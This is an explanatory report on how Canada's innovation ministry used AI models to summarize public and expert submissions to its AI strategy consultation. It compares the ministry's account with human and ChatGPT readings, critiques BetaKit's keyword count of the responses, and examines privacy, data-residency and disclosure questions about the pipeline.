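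The experts also treated speed as decisive, and some blamed the government for slow procurement, late funding decisions and regulatory delays. ISED's summary includes some of this, although Geist wrote that readers would not find it there. The summary mentions "bureaucratic" obstacles, outdated IT systems and "risk-averse purchasing behaviours", but omits the experts' warning that delay was already hurting Canada.

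Geist's complaint holds up better on capital. Some experts thought Canadian AI companies could not grow because they lacked access to domestic capital. ISED wrote vaguely about "refined tax and venture capital frameworks" and did not mention pension funds. Patrick Pichette, a partner at the venture capital firm Inovia Capital, wanted Ottawa to require the eight largest Canadian pension funds to put 1 percent of their assets into a new technology fund for five years, according to *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry* (Hemmadi, 2026). He wanted 5 percent of their capital to eventually go to national technology priorities and new industries.

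Geist's fourth example was the choice between grants and procurement. Some reports argued that grants shield companies from market discipline and that the government would help them more by buying their products. Geist wrote that the summary "simply doesn't engage with the issue." ISED did report that experts wanted the government to be an early customer, but it left out the argument that purchases should replace grants.

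Geist considered regulation the most important difference. Nearly all the experts agreed that people need to trust AI before they will use it. Some wanted regulation soon, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption, put Canadian firms at a disadvantage and cover technology that Canada does not control. According to Geist, these disagreements "largely disappear" in ISED's summary.

### One AI summary against another

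Geist's article does not quote any of the 32 reports. He compared one set of AI summaries with another, and where they differ, either could be wrong. He described his request in general terms but did not publish the full prompts, identify the model versions or post Perplexity's answer, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

The instructions given to the models could also explain part of the difference. A model asked for areas of disagreement among 28 people will list some, even if they are minor. ISED wrote that its models read the submissions to "identify common themes". If both sets of models followed their instructions, Geist's would have reported more conflict than ISED's even if no one tried to soften the results.

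Michael Geist posted ChatGPT's answer as *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (2026), and it supports the title of his article less than the article suggests. The synthesis describes "a striking level of consensus on diagnosis" and "narrower but important divergences" on policy. It places most of the disagreement in "second-order questions", such as how to define sovereignty and how quickly to regulate. Like ISED's summary, it names no Task Force members and gives no counts.

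ChatGPT's answer also overstates agreement in places. It describes a shift from grants to procurement as one of the clearest points of agreement, although several members asked for new public funds and subsidies. Geist was more careful in his article, attributing the criticism of grants to "some" reports. ChatGPT's answer also describes the dispute over regulation as a disagreement about sequencing "rather than opposition to regulation itself," but at least one member advised the government to avoid new regulations altogether.

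### The human readings

A BetaKit reporter read all 348 pages of the reports and picked out each member's most compelling ideas. *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* calls the members' diagnosis "remarkably consistent": Canada leads in AI research, lags in commercialization, and lacks computing capacity and capital. Most members wanted the government to move quickly, but their ideas for doing so varied widely and sometimes conflicted.

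Jaxson Khan also read all 32 reports. He was a senior policy adviser to Canada's innovation minister, with AI as one of his lead responsibilities (Geist, 2026, *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 258*), and now runs a company called Aperture AI. "The diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not," he said in BetaKit's *An insider’s take on Canada’s AI task force report*. BetaKit's reporter also called the diagnosis "remarkably consistent", so one may have influenced the other. But Murad Hemmadi, who covered the reports for the business news site The Logic, described much the same pattern of shared complaints and competing remedies.

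Some of the agreement on the diagnosis came from how the consultation was set up. The Task Force leaned towards industry and worked from the same questions as the public, and people who are asked how to commercialize AI will usually agree that commercialization needs to improve.

Taylor Owen, who directs a technology policy centre at McGill University, wrote about safety and public trust. He started from a different problem in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* (Owen, 2026), tracing AI's harms to the corporate incentives behind the systems, which he considered "largely insulated from democratic oversight". He wanted Canada to adopt AI, but he thought that without regulation, public distrust would put the government's investments at risk.

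The human readings therefore support a narrower version of Geist's charge. The experts mostly agreed on the problems, and ISED could fairly report that. Any false consensus in its summary was about the remedies.

### Regulation

The members' advice on regulation ranged from almost no new rules to outright bans. The table lists eight members, roughly from the lightest approach to the strictest. It draws on *Canada’s AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026), BetaKit's list and Owen's report. For Mary Wells, it also uses *Don’t let kids use risky AI models, Dean Wells urges government* (University of Waterloo, 2026).

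| Member | Advice |
|---|---|
| Daniel Debow, chair of the tech policy group Build Canada | Do not revive the failed AI act; apply existing laws; if new rules are unavoidable, keep them "clear and lightweight" and finish them within six months |
| Benjamin Bergen, then president of the Council of Canadian Innovators | It is too late for Canadian rules to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate future uses |
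| Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of Cohere | Work out where AI fits into existing laws; create a federal unit to help departments set rules for their sectors |
| Olivier Blais, co-founder of the consulting firm Moov AI | Offer a "Canadian AI trust label" that companies could earn |
| Shelly Bruce, former head of Canada's electronic intelligence agency | Set minimum security terms for large or widely used models; require companies to report serious incidents and near misses |
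| Taylor Owen, McGill University | Put binding duties on AI companies; create a commission that can audit and penalize them |
| Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo | Sort AI uses by risk, with "red lines" where the risk is too great; keep under-18s away from AI companions that are manipulative or try to form an emotional bond |
| Doyin Adeyemi, law and management student at the University of Toronto | Ban uses such as real-time biometric surveillance and systems that judge guilt; create a commission to enforce the bans |

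ISED reported "widespread support" for "streamlined regulatory frameworks that include tiered risk assessments", along with data-sharing protocols and standards for privacy and cybersecurity. "Streamlined" is close to what Debow would accept if there had to be rules at all, and "tiered" is close to what Wells proposed, but ISED combined the two into a policy that neither had recommended. Wells's top tier would also prohibit some uses by law, whereas a company that passes a risk assessment can go ahead.

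ISED's summary omits this disagreement about regulation. Its account of the Task Force reports doesn't mention bans, a new regulator or penalties, or that anyone advised against new rules. It does mention trust labels, independent auditing platforms and, a few lines later, "robust regulation". A reader could reasonably conclude that the experts wanted moderate regulation and differed only on details.

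Owen's report shows why a simple split between supporters and opponents of regulation would also have been inaccurate. He agreed with Debow that Canada did not necessarily need a general AI law, at least at first. But he wanted Parliament to bring back amended versions of the Online Harms Act, which he would have extended to AI platforms, and the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, which had been part of the same bill as the failed AI act. Under his plan, a Digital Safety Commission could demand companies' data, audit their algorithms and order them to fix problems. He explicitly called for going beyond voluntary ethics frameworks and industry self-regulation.

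If ISED had reported only that both men saw no immediate need for a general AI law, the statement would have been correct but misleading, because they disagreed about whether AI companies should have new legal duties, with penalties for breaking them.

ISED's staff almost certainly knew of these positions, because the press had already reported them. Debow's advice to "avoid new regulations" was public by December 9, when *Build Canada’s Debow calls for no new regulations, capital gains breaks* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported on a memo that reflected his submission. *Members of AI task force call for safety regulations* (Osman, 2026) covered Owen's and Wells's proposals on January 23, about ten days before ISED released its summary.

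### Foreign firms in Canadian infrastructure

*Ottawa must help speed up data centre build-out, AI advisors say* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that members agreed Canada could not expand its computing capacity alone for now, but differed on what foreign companies should do. Bergen wanted computing and cloud services that were "as Canadian as possible" and under full Canadian legal control. He also wanted Canada to resist foreign laws that let other governments demand information about Canadians. Storing data in Canada doesn't settle that problem if a foreign company holds it, because the company's own government may still be able to demand it.

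Garth Gibson, a former head of the Vector Institute, suggested starting with three 10-megawatt data centres. BetaKit reported that he called them sovereign, though his plan had international cloud providers operating them alongside Canadian companies. Adam Keating, who runs the engineering software company CoLab, went further and proposed "aggressive incentives" for companies such as OpenAI to build data centres in Canada.

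Other members tried to combine the two approaches. Ian Rae, head of the computing firm Aptum, wanted foreign technology companies to be anchor tenants of new computing campuses. He also wanted a law requiring foreign cloud companies to give a Canadian entity operational authority over critical services. Marc Etienne Ouimette, a former executive at Amazon's cloud business, wrote that a fully sovereign Canadian cloud was "unattainable in the short or medium term". He proposed reserving part of a new computing cluster for Canadian users and selling the rest to AI developers, including foreign ones.

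ISED covered one side of this fairly well. It reported that many experts wanted domestically controlled data centres, less reliance on foreign-controlled infrastructure and laws to "assert control over foreign cloud providers". Rae's proposed law fits the last of these. But ISED left out the proposals to bring in foreign companies as operators or tenants, or to pay them to build. It mentioned attracting foreign investment elsewhere, but for financing AI companies, not data centres.

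The summary includes experts' worries about foreign control, but not the view of some experts that foreign companies were the quickest way to get more computing power. Keating wanted large data centres running within nine months of their design. Canadian suppliers do not make all the necessary equipment, so a project that used only Canadian technology would probably take much longer. ISED reported calls for both speed and sovereignty without noting that the two could conflict.

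Geist's ChatGPT summary is little better on this point. It usefully lists three meanings of sovereignty but does not mention the dispute over foreign cloud companies.

### Public money

Sonia Sennik, who runs the startup program Creative Destruction Lab, asked for "procurement over grants". According to BetaKit, James Neufeld, the head of the crisis-alert company Samdesk, argued that grants and innovation programs often tie up talented people in "zombie" companies with few customers. He wanted the government to demand commercial results.

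Michael Serbinis, founder of the health technology company League, proposed three new funds worth $9 billion in total. Hemmadi reported that $2 billion would go to venture capital funds that back very young companies and another $2 billion to companies at the next stage. The remaining $5 billion would set up a sovereign wealth fund, a state-backed fund that would invest $50 million to $500 million per deal in larger companies.

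Serbinis and Neufeld disagreed less than these numbers suggest. Serbinis also opposed spreading money over many programs for struggling businesses and wanted to concentrate it on "our winners". The funds he proposed would invest in companies rather than give them grants, and the government could still buy those companies' products.

The sharper conflict was between Serbinis and Keating. Keating wanted two federal lenders, the Business Development Bank of Canada and Export Development Canada, to stop investing directly in startups and invest only through leading private funds, presumably because he thought private investors would choose better. Serbinis's largest fund would have made the government a part owner of individual companies, although the $2 billion for venture capital funds fit Keating's approach.

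Hemmadi quoted Sam Ramadori of the AI safety organization LawZero as saying that Canada did not need "yet another tax incentive or funding program". But according to BetaKit, Ramadori used the same report to propose a dedicated investment fund for AI with both civilian and military uses.

ISED reported a call for "targeted, performance-based investments (e.g. moonshot funding and grants)" and a "broad consensus" on modernizing procurement and simplifying funding. The word "performance-based" partly reflects Neufeld's demand for results, but the summary otherwise leaves out the disagreement and presents grants only as something experts wanted. It also doesn't cover who should choose the investments or whether the government should own shares in companies.

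### What ISED got right

ISED's account is much more reliable where the members agreed. BetaKit and Hemmadi both found that many members wanted the government to buy more Canadian AI, so two human readings support ISED's "broad consensus" on procurement reform. Several members wanted to change the federal research tax credit and the Industrial Research Assistance Program, as ISED reported. Others asked for faster visas for researchers, AI education from kindergarten onwards and domestic computing capacity. ISED also usually attributed views to "several" or "many" reports, without claiming that all 28 members agreed.

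Some of this material is specific enough to be useful. ISED named programs that members wanted to reform and mentioned energy, permits and the risk that foreign companies would buy Canadian startups. ISED softened the advice mostly where a member criticized the government or where accepting one proposal meant rejecting another, so Geist's statement that it did so "consistently" is too strong.

The summary also omits the experts' names. ISED could not have named most members of the public, who answered anonymously, but it published the experts' reports under their names. Without the names, readers can't weigh an expert's advice against that expert's interests. Pichette, for example, wanted the government to declare Cohere the national champion in language models and give it contracts worth more than $1 billion each. His firm is a major investor in Cohere, as Hemmadi noted. Readers can't learn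 of either the proposal or the conflict of interest from ISED's reference to "the scaling of domestic AI champions."

With names, ISED could have covered the dispute over regulation in two sentences:

Debow and Bergen advised against broad new AI rules at this stage. Owen wanted online safety and privacy laws to impose binding duties, and Wells and Adeyemi wanted to prohibit some uses of AI.

That is 33 words, compared with 41 in ISED's sentence about widespread support for streamlined frameworks.

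ISED's results page makes it even harder to tell who wanted what, because it merges the findings from the public and the Task Force into a single list of themes. One theme is "Enforce compliance", so someone who read only that page could easily think that both the public and the Task Force had called for enforcement.

None of this proves that the language models caused the softening. Scassa pointed out that people put their own spin on things "all the time", with or without AI. Officials also have reasons to avoid passages that criticize their department or commit their minister to one side of a dispute. But the omissions don't consistently favour the government's position. ISED also left out Debow's advice, which would have helped Solomon because he had suggested that he would not revive the old AI act as it stood.

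The pipeline could have produced the same result without anyone intending it. If it divided the reports into passages and labeled them by theme, Debow's warning and Wells's red lines could both have ended up under "regulatory frameworks". A model asked to summarize what those passages had in common would then have written something close to ISED's sentence. A language model can report the dispute when prompted to, as ChatGPT did in Geist's test when it called regulation the "primary fault line" among the reports. ISED could settle the question by publishing the pipeline's original output on the 32 reports, which would show whether the disagreements were missing before officials edited the text.

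## Counting what the public said

BetaKit's reporter read the Task Force reports in full, but the public's answers are too long for one reporter to read, so the news site counted words in them instead. In April 2026, it reported that Canadians were "just as concerned about AI harms as they are excited about its economic benefits". A word count can't establish that, but it does give numbers, which ISED's summary lacks. Anyone can try to improve on the count because ISED released the responses.

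### BetaKit's method and results

BetaKit took four themes from ISED's summary: economic growth, productivity, ethical harms and environmental harms. These match the themes in ISED's sentence about supporters and critics of AI, except that BetaKit had no separate theme for social harms.

Its staff used SketchEngine, an AI-assisted program for analyzing large collections of text, to find common terms in the responses. They edited the results into a list of keywords for each theme. "Ethical" and "privacy", for example, counted towards ethical harms, and "efficiency" and "automation" towards productivity. A short Python program then searched all the submissions for these words.

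| Theme | Share of entries | Total mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 35.6%, later given as 35% | More than 89,000 |
| Ethical harms | 34.6%, later given as 32% | More than 65,000 |
| Environmental harms | 27% | Not given |
| Productivity | 21% | Not given |

BetaKit did not explain why it gave two figures for each of the first two themes. Dropping the decimal would explain how 35.6 became 35, but not how 34.6 became 32. The higher figure appears next to the phrase "AI harms", so it might combine ethical and environmental harms. That would require about 90 percent of the entries that mentioned environmental harms to mention ethical ones too. The gap between growth and harms is therefore either one point or three, depending on which figures are used.

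The minister's office did not explain to BetaKit how ISED had weighted the answers, but it said the government was continuing to strengthen its engagement with under-represented groups and regions.

Carole Piovesan, the lawyer who had taken part in earlier federal consultations, told BetaKit she wasn't surprised by the competing priorities. She said such consultations usually produce "a little bit more" on preventing harm because people want the policy to account for current risks. Compared with that pattern, BetaKit's result leans slightly towards growth, possibly because ISED asked so many questions about building companies.

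ISED's summary lists AI adoption as its second major theme because it follows the order of the questionnaire, where adoption is the second pillar. That position doesn't reflect how often people raised adoption, but BetaKit relied on it to conclude that productivity might matter less to Canadians than ISED had suggested.

No academic or civil society group appears to have published its own count of the responses. Geist ran only the Task Force reports through AI models. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), an academic paper from November, used AI agents to simulate people, based on answers to PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, and had them evaluate 20 policies from the finished strategy. The paper does not treat the results as estimates of Canadian public opinion. It also used LLooM, a tool that uses a language model to find recurring concepts in text. Other researchers could try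 LLooM on ISED's file.

### What a keyword match means

A comment could count toward a theme without expressing the view that the theme's name suggests. Someone who wrote "ethical concerns are overblown" would count as mentioning ethical harms, and someone who wrote "AI will never deliver economic growth" would count under growth.

Real answers cause the same problem less obviously. The Canadian Bar Association argued in its submission that Canada needs a strong regulatory framework, partly because this would "stimulate growth, and encourage investment". A keyword count would probably record that as enthusiasm for growth, although it is an argument for rules. The association also warned that Canada "risks losing talent" without clear intellectual property law, which is a risk to the AI industry rather than a risk from AI.

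Word counts can combine unrelated meanings of the same word. "Training" was among the ten most common word families in BetaKit's count, which grouped forms such as "ethics" and "ethical". The Canadian Bar Association used "training" for both courses that teach workers about AI and the use of copyrighted works to build AI systems. An artist who objects to training AI on copyrighted works and a college that wants money to train workers would add to the same total.

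Keyword lists also miss people who make a point in other words. In the invented answer about hospitals, the respondent asked for strict liability and less water use without mentioning ethics, privacy or the environment. The lists may also miss answers in French. BetaKit's examples were all English, and a search for "ethic" or "environment" does not find *éthique* or *environnement*.

A theme with 60 keywords will also usually turn up in more entries than one with 20, even if people care about both equally. BetaKit called its lists extensive but published only examples from them. Adding one common word, such as "jobs", to the list for ethical harms could erase or reverse a gap of one to three points.

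BetaKit's headline described "a divided public", but the percentages don't show a division. If 35 percent of entries mention growth and 32 percent mention ethical harms, anywhere from zero to 32 percent could mention both. The two groups could be entirely separate, or everyone who raised ethical harms could also have written about growth, perhaps to say that Canada should pursue it carefully. Either way, at least 33 percent of entries mention neither theme. BetaKit could have measured the overlap by counting the entries in its existing data that matched both lists.

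Alex Kohut of North Poll Strategies surveyed 1,687 Canadians online in early November 2025 and asked them to choose between two government approaches to AI, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CJME. Sixty percent wanted the government to be skeptical of AI and protect people from harm, while 40 percent wanted it to be supportive and make sure the economy benefited. Respondents who cared about both had to pick one, so this result is compatible with a near tie in the word count.

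### Words that came from the questions

The ten most common word families in BetaKit's count were, in order, ethics, sector, industry, investment, risk, environment, talent, funding, training and education. The first seven appear in the 26 questions that ISED published. The Canadian Bar Association reproduced a version of the form with notes suggesting points to cover, and that version also includes "training" and "educational", so "funding" is the only one of the ten that appears in neither.

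People who answer a question tend to repeat its terms. If 2,500 people answered the question about how to attract "top AI talent" and 60 percent of them used the word "talent," it would appear in 1,500 responses even if nobody had raised the subject unprompted.

The order of the questions may have added to this. Kohut told the Canadian Press that the questionnaire was long and had required open-ended questions, so some people probably gave up partway through. That would help explain why respondents averaged fewer than six answers, and it would mean that the early questions drew far more answers than the later ones. The first four questions contain the words "industry", "ethically", "talent" and "sector".

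The word "environment" appears in only one published question, which asks about "the Canadian business enabling environment". Anyone who repeated that phrase was writing about taxes and regulations, and the Canadian Bar Association similarly wrote of an "IP environment" and a "regulatory environment". If BetaKit's list included the bare word, BetaKit would have counted some of these answers as environmental harm. But that question was one of 26, so it would account for only about 4 percent of responses if it drew an average number of answers. Even if all of those answers used the word in the business sense, most of the 27 percent would remain. People brought up the environment without a prompt, so this is one of the more convincing results in BetaKit's analysis.

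The questions alone also don't easily explain the prominence of ethics. In the Canadian Bar Association's version of the questions, forms of "ethical" appear under two questions, while "sector" or "sectoral" appears under 11. Respondents still used the ethics words more often than the sector words.

The comparison between growth and productivity is weaker because four published questions contain "grow", "growing" or "growth", but none contains "productivity", "efficiency" or "automation". This wording may explain part of the difference between 35 and 21 percent.

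An analyst can test for this by comparing how often a word appears in answers to questions that contain it and in answers to questions that don't. If "talent" appears in 60 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, the lower figure is a better guide to how many people would have raised it unprompted.

### Responses or respondents?

BetaKit reported percentages of "entries" without defining the word. An entry could be one answer to one question or everything a respondent wrote. BetaKit wrote that its program scanned "the submissions", which suggests it counted respondents, but it gave the environmental figure as a share of "responses".

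The number of mentions doesn't show whether entries are responses or respondents. If they are responses, 35 percent of 64,600 is about 22,600, and 89,000 growth terms would average about four per matching response. If they are respondents, 35 percent of 11,300 is about 3,960, and each would have used about 22 growth terms. Both averages are plausible, the first for a long paragraph and the second for someone who answered most of the questions.

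The 35 percent of responses that mention growth could have come from almost any share of people. If 22,600 responses mention growth, they could have come from as few as 870 people, or about 8 percent of respondents, who used a growth word in all 26 answers. They could also have come from nearly everyone, at about two responses each.

### Cost, error and transparency

Keyword counting is one of three practical ways to measure what is in the file. The costs below assume that a person reads one response per minute and that language models cost the same per response as the British government reported for Consult.

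| Method | Cost | Main errors | What others need to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword count of every response | Staff time to build the lists; almost no computing cost | Counts opposition as support; misses other wordings and languages | The full word lists and the program |
| Language-model labels on every response | About £310 per pass, plus checking | Misreads irony; loses rare themes; can repeat a mistake throughout the file | Prompts, model versions, themes and the label on each response |
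| Two people coding 400 random responses | About 13 hours in total | Chance variation; disagreements between coders; too few cases of rare themes | Coding instructions, the sample and both sets of labels |

A keyword program always gives the same result for the same text, and anyone with the list can see why a response matched. A language model is much better at interpreting a phrase like "ethical concerns are overblown", but outsiders can't trace its decisions in the same way. Human coders can read for meaning and explain their choices, but coding all 64,600 responses by hand would cost too much.

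The methods work better together. An analyst could use human coding to measure how often a keyword list is wrong, then correct the count. Suppose 35 percent of respondents use a growth word. Two coders read everything written by 400 of them and by 400 other respondents, all chosen at random. They find that 70 percent of the first group actually want the government to put growth first, along with 10 percent of the second group, who used other words. The corrected share is

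0.35 × 0.70 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.31,

with a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 800 respondents would have a margin of about 3.2 points. The same approach works with a language model's labels in place of the keyword list.

### How to re-analyze the file

The responses are in a single ISED spreadsheet. A copy of its catalogue record on another data portal lists no data dictionary explaining the columns. An analyst would therefore first need to check whether each row is a person or an answer, and whether the totals match the 11,300 respondents and 64,600 responses that ISED reported. Counting the answers to each question would show how many people gave up partway.

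The next step is to find duplicates. A program can match identical answers by ignoring capitalization and punctuation. To catch campaign letters that people have edited slightly, it can split each answer into overlapping runs of five words, then divide the number of runs two answers share by the number of distinct runs across both. If each answer has 100 distinct runs and they share 80, the similarity is 80/120, or about 0.67. A person should review every cluster with similarity above a chosen threshold, ignoring short answers such as "see above", which many people will have written independently.

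The analyst should keep the copies, report the results with and without the campaign, and note its size. This method will not catch answers that people wrote with a chatbot, since the wording can differ each time. Kohut raised that possibility in the CJME report and said the outcome could be "a robot telling a robot what to do for the policy".

The analyst should then count each respondent once per theme, however often that person raised it. The analyst should also say whether each percentage is out of everyone in the file or everyone who answered a relevant question.

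The results for individuals and organizations should be reported separately. If the roughly 1,900 organizations answered an average of 15 questions each, they would have supplied about 45 percent of the responses. The published file still has demographic data and descriptions of people's jobs and employers, according to Attard-Frost, so an analyst may be able to separate the two groups even if no column labels them.

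Two people should then code a random sample of respondents independently, without seeing any software's labels. Their instructions should ask them to record the topic and whether the person wants faster growth, opposes it, or only mentions it. At least one coder in each pair has to read French well. The coders should report how often they agreed before settling their differences.

The size of the sample depends on the question. A sample of 400 gives a margin of about 4.7 points for a share of 35 percent, enough to say that roughly a third of respondents hold a view. Telling 35 percent from 32 takes many more. Because one person can raise both themes, the calculation uses the share who raise only growth, *b*, and the share who raise only ethical harms, *c*. The margin of error for the gap between the themes is

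1.96 × √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*).

If the themes overlap only as much as expected by chance, 11.2 percent of people raise both, so *b* is 23.8 percent and *c* is 20.8 percent. A margin of three points requires a sample of about 1,900. That is still too small to rely on, because about half of all such samples would have a gap of less than three points and leave the result uncertain. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, the analyst replaces 1.96 with 2.8, which raises the sample to about 3,900.

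Because the file has 11,300 respondents, a standard correction for small populations reduces the required sample to about 2,900. If they gave the average number of answers, they would have written about 16,500 responses, which would take each coder about 275 hours to read. Few policy decisions depend on whether 35 or 32 percent of respondents raised a subject, so a smaller sample with a wider confidence interval would usually be better.

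These intervals apply only to the people in the file, who chose to respond. Critics who refused to fill in the form, such as OpenMedia, are not in the file. An analyst could use the same instructions to code the submissions these critics sent instead, and report the results separately.

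## Personal data, foreign models and disclosure

Respondents to ISED's consultation wrote about their jobs, their employers and sometimes their personal lives. ISED processed these answers with models from four companies, three of them American, and later published the answers online. In February, Attard-Frost asked how ISED had protected the answers. ISED's published account includes very little of this information.

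### What respondents knew

Solomon told reporters on December 11, 2025, 41 days after the consultation closed, that an internally developed AI platform was translating and summarizing the comments. He said the work complied with Treasury Board rules and that the comments would become public once it was finished, Karadeglija reported. ISED named the four models in February.

The *Summary of Inputs* reproduces only the questions from the October form, so it does not show whether the form included a notice that AI would process the responses. In June 2026, ISED's consultation page had no privacy notice and did not mention AI processing. But ISED had rewritten the page to present the results, so the October version may have had a notice.

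A well-informed respondent could have guessed that the government would use AI to analyze the submissions. The Government of Canada had already reported using Microsoft Copilot on submissions to its consultation about AI in the public service, and Scassa told Karadeglija she would have been surprised if officials weren't using AI this time. But most members of the public would not have read that earlier report, and there is no evidence that ISED warned them.

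In its next AI consultation, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), ISED did tell people before they answered that AI tools might process their feedback, depending on the volume. It also told them that their submissions might appear online and that they should leave out personal or confidential information. The consultation page did not name the tools or offer a way to opt out of AI processing, but anyone who objected could decline to take part or write more cautiously.

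Other departments' notices contain different information. Global Affairs Canada's *Share your thoughts*, a privacy notice for a consultation on an AI treaty, names the law that authorizes the department to collect people's input and explains the purpose. It also states that declining to take part will not affect people's relationship with the government.

### Attard-Frost's questions

| Question | What is known | What is still unknown |
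|---|---|---|
| Did ISED screen the responses for personal or business information? | Models "cleaned" the responses, and the published file has no respondent names | Whether anyone removed identifying details before the models read the text |
| Could respondents opt out of AI processing? | Attard-Frost wrote that they could not; ISED has not addressed this | Whether ISED considered offering a choice |
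| Did anyone train a model on the responses? | ISED has not addressed this | What ISED's contracts allowed |
| Did data leave Canada? | ISED called the pipeline "internal" | Where each model ran and who could see the text |
| Could readers identify people in the published file? | It includes demographic data, descriptions of jobs and employers, and personal anecdotes | Whether ISED assessed this risk before publishing |

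According to the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*, the Treasury Board Secretariat removed the names of people and organizations from submissions to its own consultation before using AI. That was easier with 283 online submissions than with ISED's 64,600 responses. Software can find most names, phone numbers and email addresses in a large file, but it could easily miss a sentence like "I'm the only radiologist in my town", which can identify someone just as well.

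Using a model to label responses does not change the model. The responses would become training data only if the developer kept them and later trained a model on them, or if ISED used them to fine-tune a model, which means adjusting it with extra examples. Business contracts for AI services commonly rule out training on customers' text, although the provider may still store it for a while to investigate misuse.

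ISED could settle this by publishing the relevant terms. The government has disclosed how data is handled in CANChat, a chatbot that its technology agency, Shared Services Canada, was testing for public servants. According to the federal public service strategy, CANChat keeps all data in Canada and does not use prompts to train its AI.

Part of the question is now moot because ISED has published the responses and any AI developer can download them. It still matters for anything ISED removed before publishing, such as names. It would also matter for the nearly 300 supplementary papers if ISED ran them through the pipeline, but ISED has not said whether it did.

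### Where an "internal" pipeline runs

ISED did not explain what it meant by "internal". The word may mean only that the ministry's staff built and controlled the pipeline. A program on a government computer can still send each response to a company's servers to be labelled.

Organizations usually use a language model in one of three ways. They can send text to the developer's service, which may process it in another country. They can use a cloud platform run by a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which often lets customers choose the region where the model runs. Or they can run the model on their own machines, so the text stays there.

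Cohere has made Command A available to download, so ISED could have run it on its own machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released the models ISED named for download, so ISED almost certainly used a cloud service for at least some of them. The federal public service strategy promised departments access to approved models within common government cloud platforms. If ISED used one of these platforms, the responses might have stayed in Canadian data centres. Even then, an American cloud company could face demands for the data under American law. Some Task Force members had raised this problem about Canadian data in general.

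Attard-Frost pointed out that three of the four models came from US technology companies. This doesn't establish where the data went, because a model can run outside its developer's country. But wherever the models ran, it is a fair objection to ISED's claim that the project demonstrated "responsible, Canadian-centred AI adoption".

The translation step is even less clear, because ISED has not named the tool it used. In September 2025 the government launched GCTranslate, a translation tool built on Canadian-trained models, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026). If ISED used it, that could explain why the *Summary of Inputs* refers to "Canadian models" in the plural. But Solomon described one platform that both translated and summarized.

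### Identifying people in the published file

A file without names can still identify someone if the remaining details fit only one person. Some groups in ISED's figures were very small. Of the 3,132 respondents who gave a location, 0.06 percent, or two people, chose the Northwest Territories, about five chose Yukon and about eight chose Prince Edward Island. Four respondents were under 18.

Combining details makes the groups smaller. About 28 people gave Newfoundland and Labrador as their location. If the file also lists age group and sector, many of them will be the only person with that combination. A colleague might then recognize someone from a remark about a failed software project. If the file keeps each person's answers together, that colleague could read everything the person wrote, including any criticism of their employer.

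ISED could reduce the risk by grouping the territories and smaller provinces, or by giving the full details only to researchers who agree to protect them. Neither change would affect any copies already downloaded. By April 2026 an urban research institute had put the dataset's catalogue record on its own data portal, and anyone could have downloaded the spreadsheet in the meantime.

Some of the political pressure was to identify more of the participants. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) reports that Bloc Québécois MP Maxime Blanchette-Joncas moved his motion for participants' names at the end of Solomon's testimony on February 2, and that the committee postponed it. The motion would have given the government seven days to hand over a complete list, "including identification of any contributions received anonymously", according to the parliamentary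 debates website openparliament.ca. In it, he also requested any analysis that had justified accepting anonymous contributions. The same site shows that he brought the motion back for debate at a later meeting.

The motion would have taken anonymity away from people who had answered on the understanding that they had it. A confidential check for duplicate or foreign submissions could have addressed much of his concern about foreign interference without revealing respondents' identities.

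### The federal rules

ISED wrote that the project conformed to the Treasury Board Secretariat's guidance on the responsible use of AI, but it linked to a general web page and did not name a document. Scassa understood it to mean the guide on generative AI. That guide, which is not a law, advises public servants on disclosure and warns them against putting personal information into an AI tool unless the government has suitable protections, such as a contract with the supplier.

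ISED did not explain how it had followed this advice. It reported that its AI Accelerator took part in the project's "conception and governance" to ensure "appropriate policy considerations". The Accelerator is an in-house team that had built a tool to transcribe and summarize parliamentary committee meetings. Its involvement suggests that people with relevant experience considered the rules, but it was not an independent check because the team is part of the ministry.

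The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board Secretariat introduced in 2019, is stricter. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) explains that it requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of automated decision systems. The assessment covers possible effects on rights, fairness and accountability. However, the directive applies to administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a visa or a benefit. No such decision depended on how the pipeline labeled a comment, so ISED almost certainly did not have to complete an assessment. If the ministry had done one voluntarily, it would have had to answer some of Attard-Frost's questions in advance.

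ISED noted in its transparency paper that the Privacy Act governs how federal institutions collect, use and disclose personal information. The act, which the government is reviewing, applies to information about an identifiable person. This can include the person's opinions. An anonymous comment about tax credits would normally not be covered, but it might be if the writer mentioned being the only AI professor at a particular college.

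Institutions generally have to tell people why they are collecting personal information, and may then use it for that purpose or a consistent one. People sent ISED their views so that officials would consider them for the strategy, and summarizing those views serves that purpose whether a person or a model does it. The act also gives people no general right to have a human read their submissions, so using AI to process them was probably not a breach in itself.

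Publishing the responses raises a harder legal question, because an institution normally needs consent or a specific legal exception to disclose personal information. It therefore matters whether respondents knew in October that their answers would go online, and whether any of them can be identified. Attard-Frost raised the risk of identification but did not accuse ISED of breaking the law.

### The AI register

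It is unclear whether the pipeline appears in the federal AI register. ISED's page on its use of AI does not cite an entry, and Scassa discussed the register and the pipeline in the same post without mentioning one. The Treasury Board Secretariat says the register lists where and how federal institutions are using or testing AI, which seems to include this project. But the first version of the register came out in November 2025, when ISED may still have been building the pipeline.

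Das and colleagues found that the register lists a system's purpose, developer, vendor, data sources and results. It also records whether a system involves a personal information bank, the government's term for a collection of personal information searchable by name or another identifier. A completed entry might therefore show which company supplied the models and whether ISED treated the responses as personal information. None of the fields Das and colleagues list covers where a model runs or whether the supplier may train on the data.

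Their study covered all the systems in the first version of the register, from 42 departments and agencies. Public servants were the users of 86 percent of them, mostly for efficiency, and ISED's pipeline would fit that description. The entries tended to describe the technology but leave out what judgments staff made, how much training they had and how they dealt with uncertain results. The researchers concluded that the register makes AI systems visible without giving people a way to challenge them.

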